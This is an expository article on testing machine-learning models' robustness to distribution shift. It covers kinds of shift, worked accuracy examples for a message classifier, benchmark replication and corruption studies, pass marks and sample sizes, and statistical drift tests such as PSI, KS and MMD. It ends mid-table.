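# Testing a model's robustness by comparing its input distribution with its outputs

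## What is compared, and the ways data can shift

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to examples. Its developers usually measure its accuracy on examples held back from the same collection, then use it on new data, perhaps from other customers, another hospital or a later year. Whether the measured accuracy carries over depends on how the new data differ. A tester can start to find out from two records that many systems already keep: the inputs that arrive and the outputs that the model returns. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that researchers have put far more work into building models that cope with new data than into testing how well a given model copes. They also want tests to show where a model works and where it doesn't, rather than only whether it is good or bad.

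### The model and its data

The model stays fixed between measurements, with no retraining or changes to its settings. Here f is the model, x is an input, f(x) is the output and y is the right answer. If x is a chest X-ray, y is what the patient actually has and f(x) is the model's diagnosis.

The same input can have different right answers. Two customers might both ask, "Where is my parcel now?", but the right answer may differ if only one of them is waiting for medicine. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore treats the right answer as a probability distribution P(y|x), the chance of each answer y given the input x. This allows for hidden influences on the answer and for mistakes in the labels. One correct label per input is the special case in which a single answer has probability 1.

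The input distribution P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs in a given setting. Accuracy then follows from P(x), P(y|x) and the model:

accuracy = Σ P(x) · a(x), where a(x) = P(y = f(x) | x)

The sum runs over all inputs, and a(x) is the chance that the model is right on input x. Since f is fixed, accuracy can change only if P(x) or P(y|x) changes.

The comparison uses two datasets. The reference data are labeled with correct answers and come from a setting where the tester already knows how well the model performs. The target data come from the setting the tester wants to know about and are often unlabeled. Distribution shift is any difference in the joint distribution P(x, y) between the two datasets.

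### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Probability theory offers two ways to take a joint distribution apart. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict what students know, writes them in one line:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The usual kinds of shift come from asking which factor moves.

In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) also counts differences in people's requests to language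 models across time, places and user groups as covariate shift.

In **label shift**, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. The standard example, used in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose 80% of sick patients and 5% of healthy patients have a fever, and a crude model diagnoses the disease in everyone with a fever. When 10% of patients are sick, the model's accuracy is 93.5% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 95%). When 30% are sick, its accuracy falls to 90.5%.

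In **concept shift**, the relation between an input and its right answer, P(y|x), changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example "Which team does Messi play for?" A model whose training ended before 2023 may still answer Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami, because the right answer has changed since then while the wording of the question has stayed the same.

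Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift", covariate shift is also called "virtual drift", and concept shift is also called "concept drift". A bigger problem is that the definitions overlap. In the fever example, a feverish patient has a 64% chance of being sick when the disease is at 10%, and an 87% chance when it is at 30%. So P(y|x) has changed, although nothing about the disease has. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the same observation in general form. A loose definition of concept shift, "P(y|x) changes", therefore includes most cases of label shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) follows a stricter usage, which limits the term to cases where P(x) or P(y) stays the same while the relation between x and y changes. Cases where everything changes at once go into a class of "other" shifts, which is often where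 real changes belong.

Covariate shift and label shift can also coincide. If each input has exactly one right answer, a rise in one class brings more inputs of that class but leaves P(y|x) unchanged at 0 or 1 for every input, so the change is both a label shift and a covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this overlap by counting a change as covariate shift only if P(x|y) changes as well. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, label shift cannot be told apart from covariate shift using data alone.

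The tester then has to know how the data arise. As a rule of thumb, Dive into Deep Learning suggests assuming covariate shift where the input causes the answer, and label shift where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Course notes from the University of Pennsylvania call the second direction "anti-causal", because the model predicts a cause from its effect. The same notes treat shifts over time, between environments and between groups as a mostly separate matter. That seems right and avoids some confusion, because a tester who knows that the data are from a later year knows where a shift came from, but not which factor moved.

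### What robustness means

Here, a model is robust if a stated property of its outputs holds when the distribution changes. The property is usually accuracy, but it could be the share of sick patients the model misses. This definition is close to common usage. Hornischer (2026) notes that AI researchers, if they define the word at all, usually mean some immunity to distribution shift, such as when a model trained on patients from a few hospitals is used in many.

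A usable claim of robustness specifies which property should hold, over what range of distributions, and how much loss is tolerable. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what" and argues that a system can be robust in one context and not in another. It describes a technical standard for neural networks that defines robustness as keeping up performance under any circumstances, which no finite test could establish. The paper's main subject, the EU's AI Act, requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but names no metric or threshold.

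A stable output distribution doesn't show that a model is good, since a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer has one under any shift. Some shifts should also change a good model's outputs. For example, if a disease becomes more common, the model should diagnose it more often.

Robustness to distribution shift also differs from adversarial robustness, which is resistance to deliberately altered inputs. An attacker takes an input and looks for a small change that makes the model wrong. It doesn't matter how rarely that altered input would occur naturally, and one success may be all the attacker needs. Under distribution shift, by contrast, a weakness lowers accuracy in proportion to how often inputs trigger it. The two can overlap in practice, because once spammers send their reworded messages in bulk, those messages are part of the target data.

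Success with either adversarial changes or natural shifts does not guarantee success with the other. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested image models on the small changes that occur between frames of a video. Most techniques for improving robustness did not help, but adversarial training, which trains a model against altered images, did. On two video datasets, models trained this way were on average 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points more accurate than expected from their ordinary test scores. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) examined shifts in spurious features, which are input properties, such as an image's background, that go with the right answer in the reference data but may not elsewhere. Adversarial training affects how much a model relies on such features, and improving one kind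 of robustness can reduce the other. Both studies predate today's models, so their figures are historical, but the distinction still holds, and a tester with evidence of one kind of robustness needs separate evidence of the other.

### A message classifier in three settings

Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort customers' messages into "urgent" and "routine". On the reference data it is right on 95% of short messages and 70% of long ones, and 80% of the messages are short. Its accuracy is

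0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%

The company then replaces its contact form with one that has a bigger text box, and customers write more. Now 40% of messages are short:

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%

The classifier has not changed, and it performs exactly as well on each kind of message as before. Its overall score fell ten points because more of the messages are now of the kind it was always bad at. Such a change in the mix of inputs is called covariate shift.

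Next, the company changes its rule about what counts as urgent. The new rule affects only cases that customers describe at length, and accuracy on long messages falls to 60%:

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 60% = 74%

| Setting | Short messages | Accuracy on short | Accuracy on long | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| More long messages | 40% | 95% | 70% | 80% |
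| More long messages, new rule | 40% | 95% | 60% | 74% |

The change from the second setting to the third is concept shift in the strict sense, because the inputs stay the same and only the right answers differ. The change from the first to the third combines both kinds of shift, and working out how much of the 16-point drop comes from each requires a separate method.

In the first two settings, accuracy is 70% plus a quarter of the percentage of short messages. If 85% is accurate enough for the company, the classifier is robust to any mix with at least 60% short messages, as long as the right answers don't change. A shift can also raise accuracy. With 95% short messages, it would be almost 94%.

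Yu and colleagues call a change in the proportions of known groups a subpopulation shift. The calculation works only if the messages within each group are like those before the shift. "Long messages" is a broad group. If the new ones run to 900 words and the old ones ran to 200, accuracy on long messages could move away from 70% even though no right answer has changed. A fall to 60% within a group is therefore not, by itself, evidence of concept shift. In the example it is, because the messages in the third setting are assumed to be just like those in the second.

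### What the records show and what they hide

The company has logs of the messages and the classifier's outputs, but it doesn't have the right answers for the new messages. Suppose the classifier marks 10% of short messages and 30% of long ones as urgent. It then marks 14% of all messages urgent in the reference setting (0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 30%) and 22% after the change of form. The company can see that the messages have got longer and that the classifier marks more of them urgent, and either change would be a good reason to look closer.

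After the change of rule the classifier still marks 22% urgent. The logs look exactly as they did when accuracy was 80%, and it is now 74%. More care with the logs would not help. For a fixed model, the share of inputs that get output c is the total probability of the inputs that f maps to c:

P(f(x) = c) = Σ P(x), over all x with f(x) = c

This formula does not include the right answer y. If a fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, its outputs can change only when its inputs do, so a change in the right answers alone changes neither log. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight. The pictures stay the same, but a classifier that was perfect is now wrong on all of them.

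The input log can also be incomplete. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is about shifts in variables that a language model cannot capture from the text, which methods that look only at the observable part of a shift fail to address. To see how this works, let z be something that bears on the right answer and is missing from x. Then

P(y|x) = Σ P(z|x) P(y|x, z)

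The kind of shift depends partly on what information the company records. Suppose the message "Where is my parcel now?" is urgent if the parcel contains medicine and routine if it doesn't. If the share of these messages that concern medicine rises from 20% to 50%, so does the share that are urgent. This is concept shift if the input is only the text, but covariate shift if the input also includes the parcel's contents. In the second case, checking the order records would have revealed the shift.

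Inputs can also shift between two kinds that the model handles equally well, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The share of urgent outputs can stay level during a shift if the model marks both kinds urgent equally often. A visible change in the logs is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not measure any loss of accuracy. Accuracy can also change while the logs stay the same, so unlabelled data alone cannot show whether it has changed.

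This determines the order of the work. The tester first chooses the reference data, the target data and the loss that would count as failure, then checks whether inputs and outputs have changed. Next, they estimate accuracy on the target data, using whatever assumption about the kind of shift they can defend. They then test the model on chosen inputs to find weaknesses that the logs have too little data to reveal or cannot show at all. Finally, if performance has dropped, they trace the drop to its causes.

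## Setting up the test: reference data, shifted data and pass mark

Before comparing any data, the tester has to decide what claim to test, which inputs it covers, what property of the outputs to measure and what result counts as a pass. A tester who has already seen the results can nearly always find a version of the claim that fits them.

### The claim and the property

For the message classifier in the last section, a testable claim would be that it correctly classifies at least 85% of all the messages customers send through the new form in the form's first six months. The labelled sample then has to be drawn from all of those messages. If the company labels only messages that led to complaints, perhaps because someone has already read them, it learns only how accurate the classifier is on that group.

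Robustness tests usually measure accuracy, but they can also measure other properties. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it classifies 1,000 messages with 70% confidence, it should get about 700 right. A language model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. Consistency is how often an output stays the same when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

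A shift in the data can lower a model's accuracy without affecting its calibration. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 95% on short messages and 70% on long ones, which matches its accuracy on each. If customers start to write longer messages and its accuracy falls by ten points, its average confidence also falls by ten points, so it is still perfectly calibrated. That may be good enough for a company that passes low-confidence messages to staff.

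The tester can measure refusal rate and consistency without right answers, but neither shows by itself whether the outputs are right.

The choice of property can also change which shift looks worst. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict the paths of road users for self-driving cars, under three shifts. Moving to more dangerous scenes raised the error in the predicted end position by 11% on average, the smallest rise of the three, but it raised the rate of predicted collisions by 26%, the largest.

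### The reference data

The reference score is only useful if the developers did not use the reference data to train the model or to choose its settings. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide a measured drop into three parts. In terms of accuracy A:

measured drop = (A on reference sample − A on reference population) + (A on reference population − A on target population) + (A on target population − A on target sample)

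Only the middle part comes from the shift. The last part comes from chance in drawing the target sample, and a bigger sample shrinks it. The first part comes from both chance and tuning. If the developers tried fifty configurations and kept the one that scored best on the reference sample, that score is probably too high, and the model will seem to get worse on any new data, shifted or not. Testing the model on a fresh sample from the old setting avoids this problem.

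The target data need the same protection. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting models on faulty sensor readings but chose each model's settings using only fault-free data. If they had chosen the settings that worked best on the test faults, the scores would have overstated how well the models handle unforeseen faults.

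### Splits by time, place and user group

Records that include a date, location or customer type often already contain shifts. The tester can use last year's messages as reference data and this year's as target data, or compare one hospital with another. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with such shifts, includes photographs from camera traps, motion- or heat-activated cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. Models trained on photographs from some cameras do poorly on photographs from new ones. The photographs differ between cameras in lighting, colour, angle, background and vegetation, and in how common each animal is.

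A split like this captures a shift that really happened, but it combines several changes. New backgrounds change how pictures of a given animal look, new animal frequencies change the proportions of the right answers, and a lower score does not show how much each contributed. A split also covers only the variation in the records. If all the company's customers so far have been German, no split of its messages can show how the classifier will do in Brazil. Yu and colleagues find that most image datasets built for such tests cover only one kind of shift.

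Navarro's group made more deliberate splits of about 45,000 recorded driving scenes. They scored each scene on one characteristic and held out one end of the range, such as the 15% of scenes most safety-relevant to the car. This method needs no new data and keeps the format and quality of the recordings the same. A fair test requires that the model has not trained on the held-out scenes, so the group trained every model afresh for each split. A tester with a finished model can only split data from outside its training set, and such data can be hard to identify if the model was trained on much of the web.

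### New copies of a benchmark

Another option is to collect a benchmark again by the same procedure. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was then the main test of image classifiers. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid annotators nearly the same instructions. Accuracy on the new set, ImageNet-V2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The model that scored highest on the original fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, and their new scores rose linearly with their old ones.

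These models are long out of date, but the search for the cause of the drop still matters to anyone who builds a test set. For each photograph, at least ten annotators judged whether it showed the stated object. The share who said yes is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all with labels that they had checked, and changed only the selection rule:

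| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take photographs with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take those with the highest frequency | 93% | +2.1 points |

So the selection rule alone could move accuracy by almost 14 points. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a bias in the first rule, even though it looks like the fair one. Ten annotators give only a rough measure of how recognisable a photograph is. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out most poor photographs, while the new pool still contained many. Among photographs that eight out of ten annotators accepted, a new one was therefore more likely than an original one to be a mediocre photograph with a lucky score.

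Their simplified model of the process gives an idea of the size of this effect. With n annotators per photograph, the "matched" set is a mixture in which a share

k / (n + k)

has the distribution of the unfiltered pool, where k depends on the shape of that pool. With k = 4 and ten annotators, the share is 4/14, or 29%. With forty annotators it is 9%. When Engstrom and colleagues asked forty annotators about each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the copies. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points either way.

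A new copy can thus show whether a reference score holds up when measured again, but it is a poor guide to a changed world, because its makers try to keep everything the same and their selection rule may introduce an unintended shift. The message company would introduce such a shift if its reference data included messages on which its annotators disagreed but it discarded all such messages from the new data.

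### Artificial corruption

A tester can also damage the reference inputs on purpose. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, each at five levels of severity. The tester knows exactly what changed and doesn't need to relabel the images, because the original labels still apply.

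Artificially corrupted test data does not reflect how often each kind of damage occurs in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average accuracy over corruptions at their real-world frequencies, but their benchmark weights all 15 kinds equally. If a roadside camera encounters fog on 2% of days but compresses every image, an equally weighted average misstates its performance. Windmann and colleagues warn that their simulated sensor faults have the same limitation, and recommend checking the results against faults recorded on the system being tested.

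A corruption is also no longer a shift if the training data already contain it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that web-scale training data include blurred and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C, so a high score may only mean that the model was trained on similar images. They designed six more unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. These are much less likely to be in the training data, but few real cameras will produce them.

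Splitting the data along the dimension that the claim is about is usually the best start, because the shift comes from real data. Artificial corruption can then cover conditions missing from the records, such as fog if all the recorded days were clear.

### Pass marks

Suppose classifier A's accuracy falls from 90% on the reference data to 80% on the target data, and classifier B's falls from 70% to 66%. If the pass mark is 85% accuracy on the target data, both fail. If the pass mark is a drop of at most five percentage points, B passes and A fails, although A is more accurate on both datasets.

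Comparing two models on the same data helps to show whether the data are simply hard. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error rate on corrupted images by that of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They also compute a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images. Suppose AlexNet's error rate rises from 40% to 80% under corruption, and a newer model's from 20% to 60%. The first measure is 60/80, or 75%, which looks like progress. The relative measure is 40/40, or 100%, because both models' error rates rose by 40 points. The results for real models were similar. ResNet-50, a successor of AlexNet, averaged 76.7% on the first measure, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found no improvement in relative robustness between the two families of models.

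People can also serve as the comparison. Li and colleagues had 19 volunteers classify distorted images in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best of the volunteers.

Navarro and colleagues use two comparisons together, because a weak model can lose little simply by having little to lose. Their quality score compares a model with a naive baseline, which predicts a car's path from its own past movement, with no map and no other road users. Their stability score compares the model with the same model trained and tested on random splits, without the shift. Each score uses the ratio

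r = comparison error / model error

on familiar scenes and on held-out scenes, and combines the two as √(r_familiar × r_held-out). A value above 1 means that the model did better than its comparison.

For example, when scenes are split by number of irrelevant road users, a model called Wayformer has an error of 2.9 metres in the final predicted position on held-out scenes, compared with 12.8 metres for the baseline. On this measure, Wayformer's quality is √(4.68 × 4.33), or about 4.5, and its stability is √(0.95 × 0.79), or 0.87. The baseline's stability is 0.88, so it would rank slightly above Wayformer on stability alone, despite having about four times the error. Averaged over all measures and all three shifts, the ranking by quality was close to the reverse of the ranking by stability.

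The quality score averages five error measures, which hides that Wayformer did worse than the naive baseline on collisions in all three held-out sets. Both scores also depend on the choice of baseline, which the authors call an open problem. The stability score compares two separately trained models, so it describes a design and its training more than one finished model. For a fixed model, the tester can use that model's own reference score instead.

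Windmann and colleagues report three numbers: error without faults, error under the worst fault, and the ratio of the second to the first. On data from an electricity transformer, a different model was best on each. As already described, a model can have a low ratio even when its fault-free error is poor. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, had the second-lowest ratio on two datasets where its fault-free error was no better than that of a rule that repeats the last reading.

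The decision to use a model should depend first on its absolute score on the target data, because that score reflects the errors customers experience. The drop from the reference score is worth reporting beside it as a sign of how sensitive the model is to the shift. A model can also pass overall with 85% while scoring only 70% on long messages, so a company that cares about long messages needs a separate pass mark for them.

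### How many labelled examples

A small difference in accuracy takes many labels to detect. For two independent random samples of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

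Telling 90% from 88% requires n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 labelled examples in each sample. Telling 90% from 80% requires n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200. With only 200 in each sample, the tester has about a one in ten chance of detecting a true drop from 90% to 88%, so finding "no significant drop" is little evidence of robustness.

A tester needs fewer labels if the reference set is so large that its accuracy is practically certain. About 1,900 target examples are then enough to detect the two-point drop. Corrupted copies reduce the number further, because the same image appears in both versions and the tester needs to count only the images whose result changes. If 4% of images go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 1,200 images are enough.

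An absolute pass mark needs a margin as well. If a classifier scores 86% on 200 messages, the 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 91%, so the score does not establish that the classifier meets a pass mark of 85%. With 10,000 examples, as in ImageNet-V2, the interval extends at most one percentage point either way.

These figures assume that the examples are independent. A thousand photographs from one camera trap are mostly evidence about one place, so the number of cameras matters more than the number of photographs for a claim about new places.

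### Systems that act

A message classifier and the driving models above, which predict paths in recorded scenes, receive the same inputs whatever they output, but a robot's actions affect its later inputs. If a robot knocks over a cup, its next camera image shows a fallen cup. Its input distribution therefore depends on the model as well as the setting, and two models that start in the same room soon receive different inputs. The tester can't test one model by replaying the inputs that another received. Each model has to run in the changed setting, and one complete attempt at a task counts as one example.

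*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot arms that follow written instructions, separates two kinds of change. A static shift, such as a moved camera, is in place before the robot starts and follows fixed rules throughout. A runtime intervention happens during the task, when the interaction so far meets some condition. For example, an object might move after the robot has begun to reach for it. The benchmark has 22 static shifts and 20 runtime interventions, and the paper reports tests of 17 models on held-out tasks.

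In unchanged conditions the models succeeded in 64% to 98.5% of attempts. Runtime interventions lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average and static shifts by about 32, so changes during the task were not harder overall. But the two sets contain different disturbances, so matched pairs are more informative. One model, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 57% of attempts when the place where it had to put an object was changed before the task began, and in 29% when that place changed during the task. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6% success when the change was made before the task and 61% when it was made during it. Perhaps this is because a robot that has already done part of the task with a normal view has less left to get wrong.

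Testing changes one at a time is not enough if the claim covers a setting where several things change together. Five models each succeeded in 70% to 99% of attempts under each of four disturbances alone, but none succeeded in more than 13% under any of three combinations of those disturbances.

### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The Act sets no threshold, so the provider has to choose a pass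 mark and be able to defend it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

ISO/IEC 24029 is a voluntary international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range, such as every image whose brightness differs from the original's by no more than a set amount. Such a proof is stronger evidence than testing any sample from that range, but the tester still has to find out whether the target inputs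 fall inside it.

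## Testing whether inputs and outputs have changed

Any two samples of messages differ a little by chance, even if nothing about the customers has changed. A two-sample test gives a p-value, which is the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as the observed ones do. If the p-value is below a level that the tester set in advance, usually 5%, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

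The message company can run one such test on the messages and another on the classifier's outputs, and neither test needs the right answers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The tester converts the data into a simpler representation, runs a test suited to that representation and, if there are several tests, corrects for their number.

### Choosing a representation

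Whole messages or photographs are hard to compare directly, so the company could first replace each with a representation, which is a category, a number or a list of numbers. For a message, this could be its length, language or time of arrival. It could also be the classifier's own output or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar numbers.

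Each of these discards information. If the company compares only lengths, it will not notice when customers start asking about refunds instead of parcels in messages of the same length. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are easy to construct, but expect them to be rare when nobody is trying to fool the test. Changes in named properties are easy to understand, but embeddings can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, so it makes sense to test both.

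### Categories and the population stability index

The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, compares the shares of each category in two datasets. If category j has share pⱼ in the reference data and qⱼ in the target data, then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Let pⱼ and qⱼ be the shares of messages in category j under the old distribution P and the new distribution Q. When the share of short messages falls from 80% to 40% and all other messages form a second category, Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) is 0.4 × ln 2 + 0.4 × ln 3 ≈ 0.72. This equals the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ).

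By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 is a small change and one above 0.25 a large change that calls for action. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2 instead. Neither limit takes account of how much data the tester has. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, builds on a better rule that Yurdakul and Naranjo proved in 2021. If nothing has changed, and there are n reference examples, m target examples and r categories, then in large samples

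(nm / (n + m)) · PSI

follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose the company sorts messages into ten topics and takes 100 from each period. Even with no change at all, the PSI will average about 0.18, because a chi-squared variable with nine degrees of freedom averages 9 and nm/(n + m) is 50. The rule of thumb would call that a moderate change. With 10,000 from each period, a PSI of just 0.0034 is significant at the 5% level.

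The classifier's outputs show the opposite problem. When customers start to write longer messages, the share marked urgent rises from 14% to 22%, which is a PSI of only 0.044, or "little change", although accuracy has fallen by ten points. With 1,000 messages from each period, the statistic is 500 × 0.044 = 22, far above the limit of 3.84 for two categories. Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts O with the counts E that would be expected without a change, gives almost the same value:

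X² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 2 × 40²/180 + 2 × 40²/820 = 21.7

PSI can't be calculated if a category is empty in one dataset, because the logarithm is then undefined. This happens whenever customers raise a new topic. For such data, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each dataset with the average of the two and so never divides by zero.

### Single numbers, and many tests at once

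For a number such as message length, the tester can avoid categories altogether. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the cumulative distribution F(z), the share of examples with a value of at most z. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

Z = max |F_reference(z) − F_target(z)|, over all z

At the boundary between short and long messages, the curves are at 80% and 40%, so Z is at least 0.4. With 100 messages in each sample, any Z above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level.

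An embedding has many numbers, and running a separate KS test on each makes false alarms likely. With 32 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests K, so the tester reports a change only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K, which is 0.0016 for 32 tests. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

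Bonferroni is strict if the company monitors many properties and wants to know which of them changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ba applies to this case, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the properties it flags. The tester sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × (its rank)/K, and flags the properties corresponding to that p-value and all those before it. Suppose the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, and the rest are above 0.2. Bonferroni's limit is 0.0025, so it flags one property. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first three are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so it flags all three. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to depend on one another in certain ways.

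### Whole vectors: maximum mean discrepancy and domain classifiers

Testing each property separately can miss a change in how the properties are related. Suppose the long messages used to be in English and are now in German, while the share of long messages and the share of German messages have both stayed at half.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors. It needs a kernel k(a, b), a measure of how similar two examples are. Rabanser and colleagues use exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, and set σ to the median distance between examples. For reference examples x₁ … xₙ and target examples x′₁ … x′ₘ, the estimate is

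MMD² = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The first two sums leave out pairs that match an example with itself. The formula adds the average similarity within the reference data to the average similarity within the target data, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two datasets.

For example, let the kernel k be 1 if two messages are both short or both long, and 0 otherwise. Two random reference messages match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two target messages with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and a reference and a target message with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. So MMD² is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32, whereas it would be 0 without a shift.

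A permutation test turns this number into a p-value. The tester mixes the two samples, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes and calculates MMD² again. If nine of 999 shuffles give a value at least as high as the original, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. Shuffling works for any measure of distance, but it assumes that the examples are independent. If 50 customers sent all the messages, and each wrote in only one of the periods, the tester should shuffle customers instead of messages.

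A domain classifier is a second model trained to tell reference inputs from target inputs. The tester takes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on half of them and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. Suppose the other half contains 100 messages from each period, and the classifier has learned to label long messages "target" and short ones "reference". It labels 80 reference messages and 60 target messages correctly, or 140 of 200. Guessing would average 100 correct answers with a standard deviation of about 7, so 140 would be very unlikely if the distributions were the same.

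The domain classifier also gives each input a probability of coming from the target data. The tester can read the examples with the highest probabilities to see what changed. Some methods also derive importance weights from these probabilities to estimate accuracy without labels.

### Text and MAUVE

All these methods work on embeddings of text. MAUVE, a measure from 2021, was made for comparing machine-written text with human text, but it can compare any two collections, such as last year's prompts and this year's, or a language model's answers to each. It embeds the texts, groups the embeddings into clusters and counts the share of each collection in each cluster. This gives two lists of shares, P and Q. For every mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1, it calculates the point

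( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)) )

where c is a scaling constant, usually 5. These points form a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. Identical collections score 1, and collections with almost nothing in common score close to 0. If the only two clusters were short and long messages, the company's move from 80/20 to 40/60 would score about 0.74.

The score depends on the embedding model, the number of clusters and the number of texts, so a tester cannot compare scores from different set-ups. It also has no p-value, but a permutation test can supply one.

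### What Rabanser and colleagues found

Rabanser and colleagues compared representations and tests on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered only the target images, in ten ways. These included adding noise at three strengths; rotating, moving and enlarging the image at three strengths; making adversarial changes; and removing images of one class. They varied the share of images affected from 10% to 100%, and the number of target images from 10 to 10,000. They ran all tests at the 5% significance level and averaged each result over five random splits of the data.

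The representations they tried were raw pixels, several ways to compress an image into 32 numbers, and the outputs of a classifier trained on the reference data. The classifier's softmax outputs are the probabilities it assigns to the ten classes. The table shows the share of all the simulated shifts that each combination detected.

| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
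|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS with Bonferroni | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
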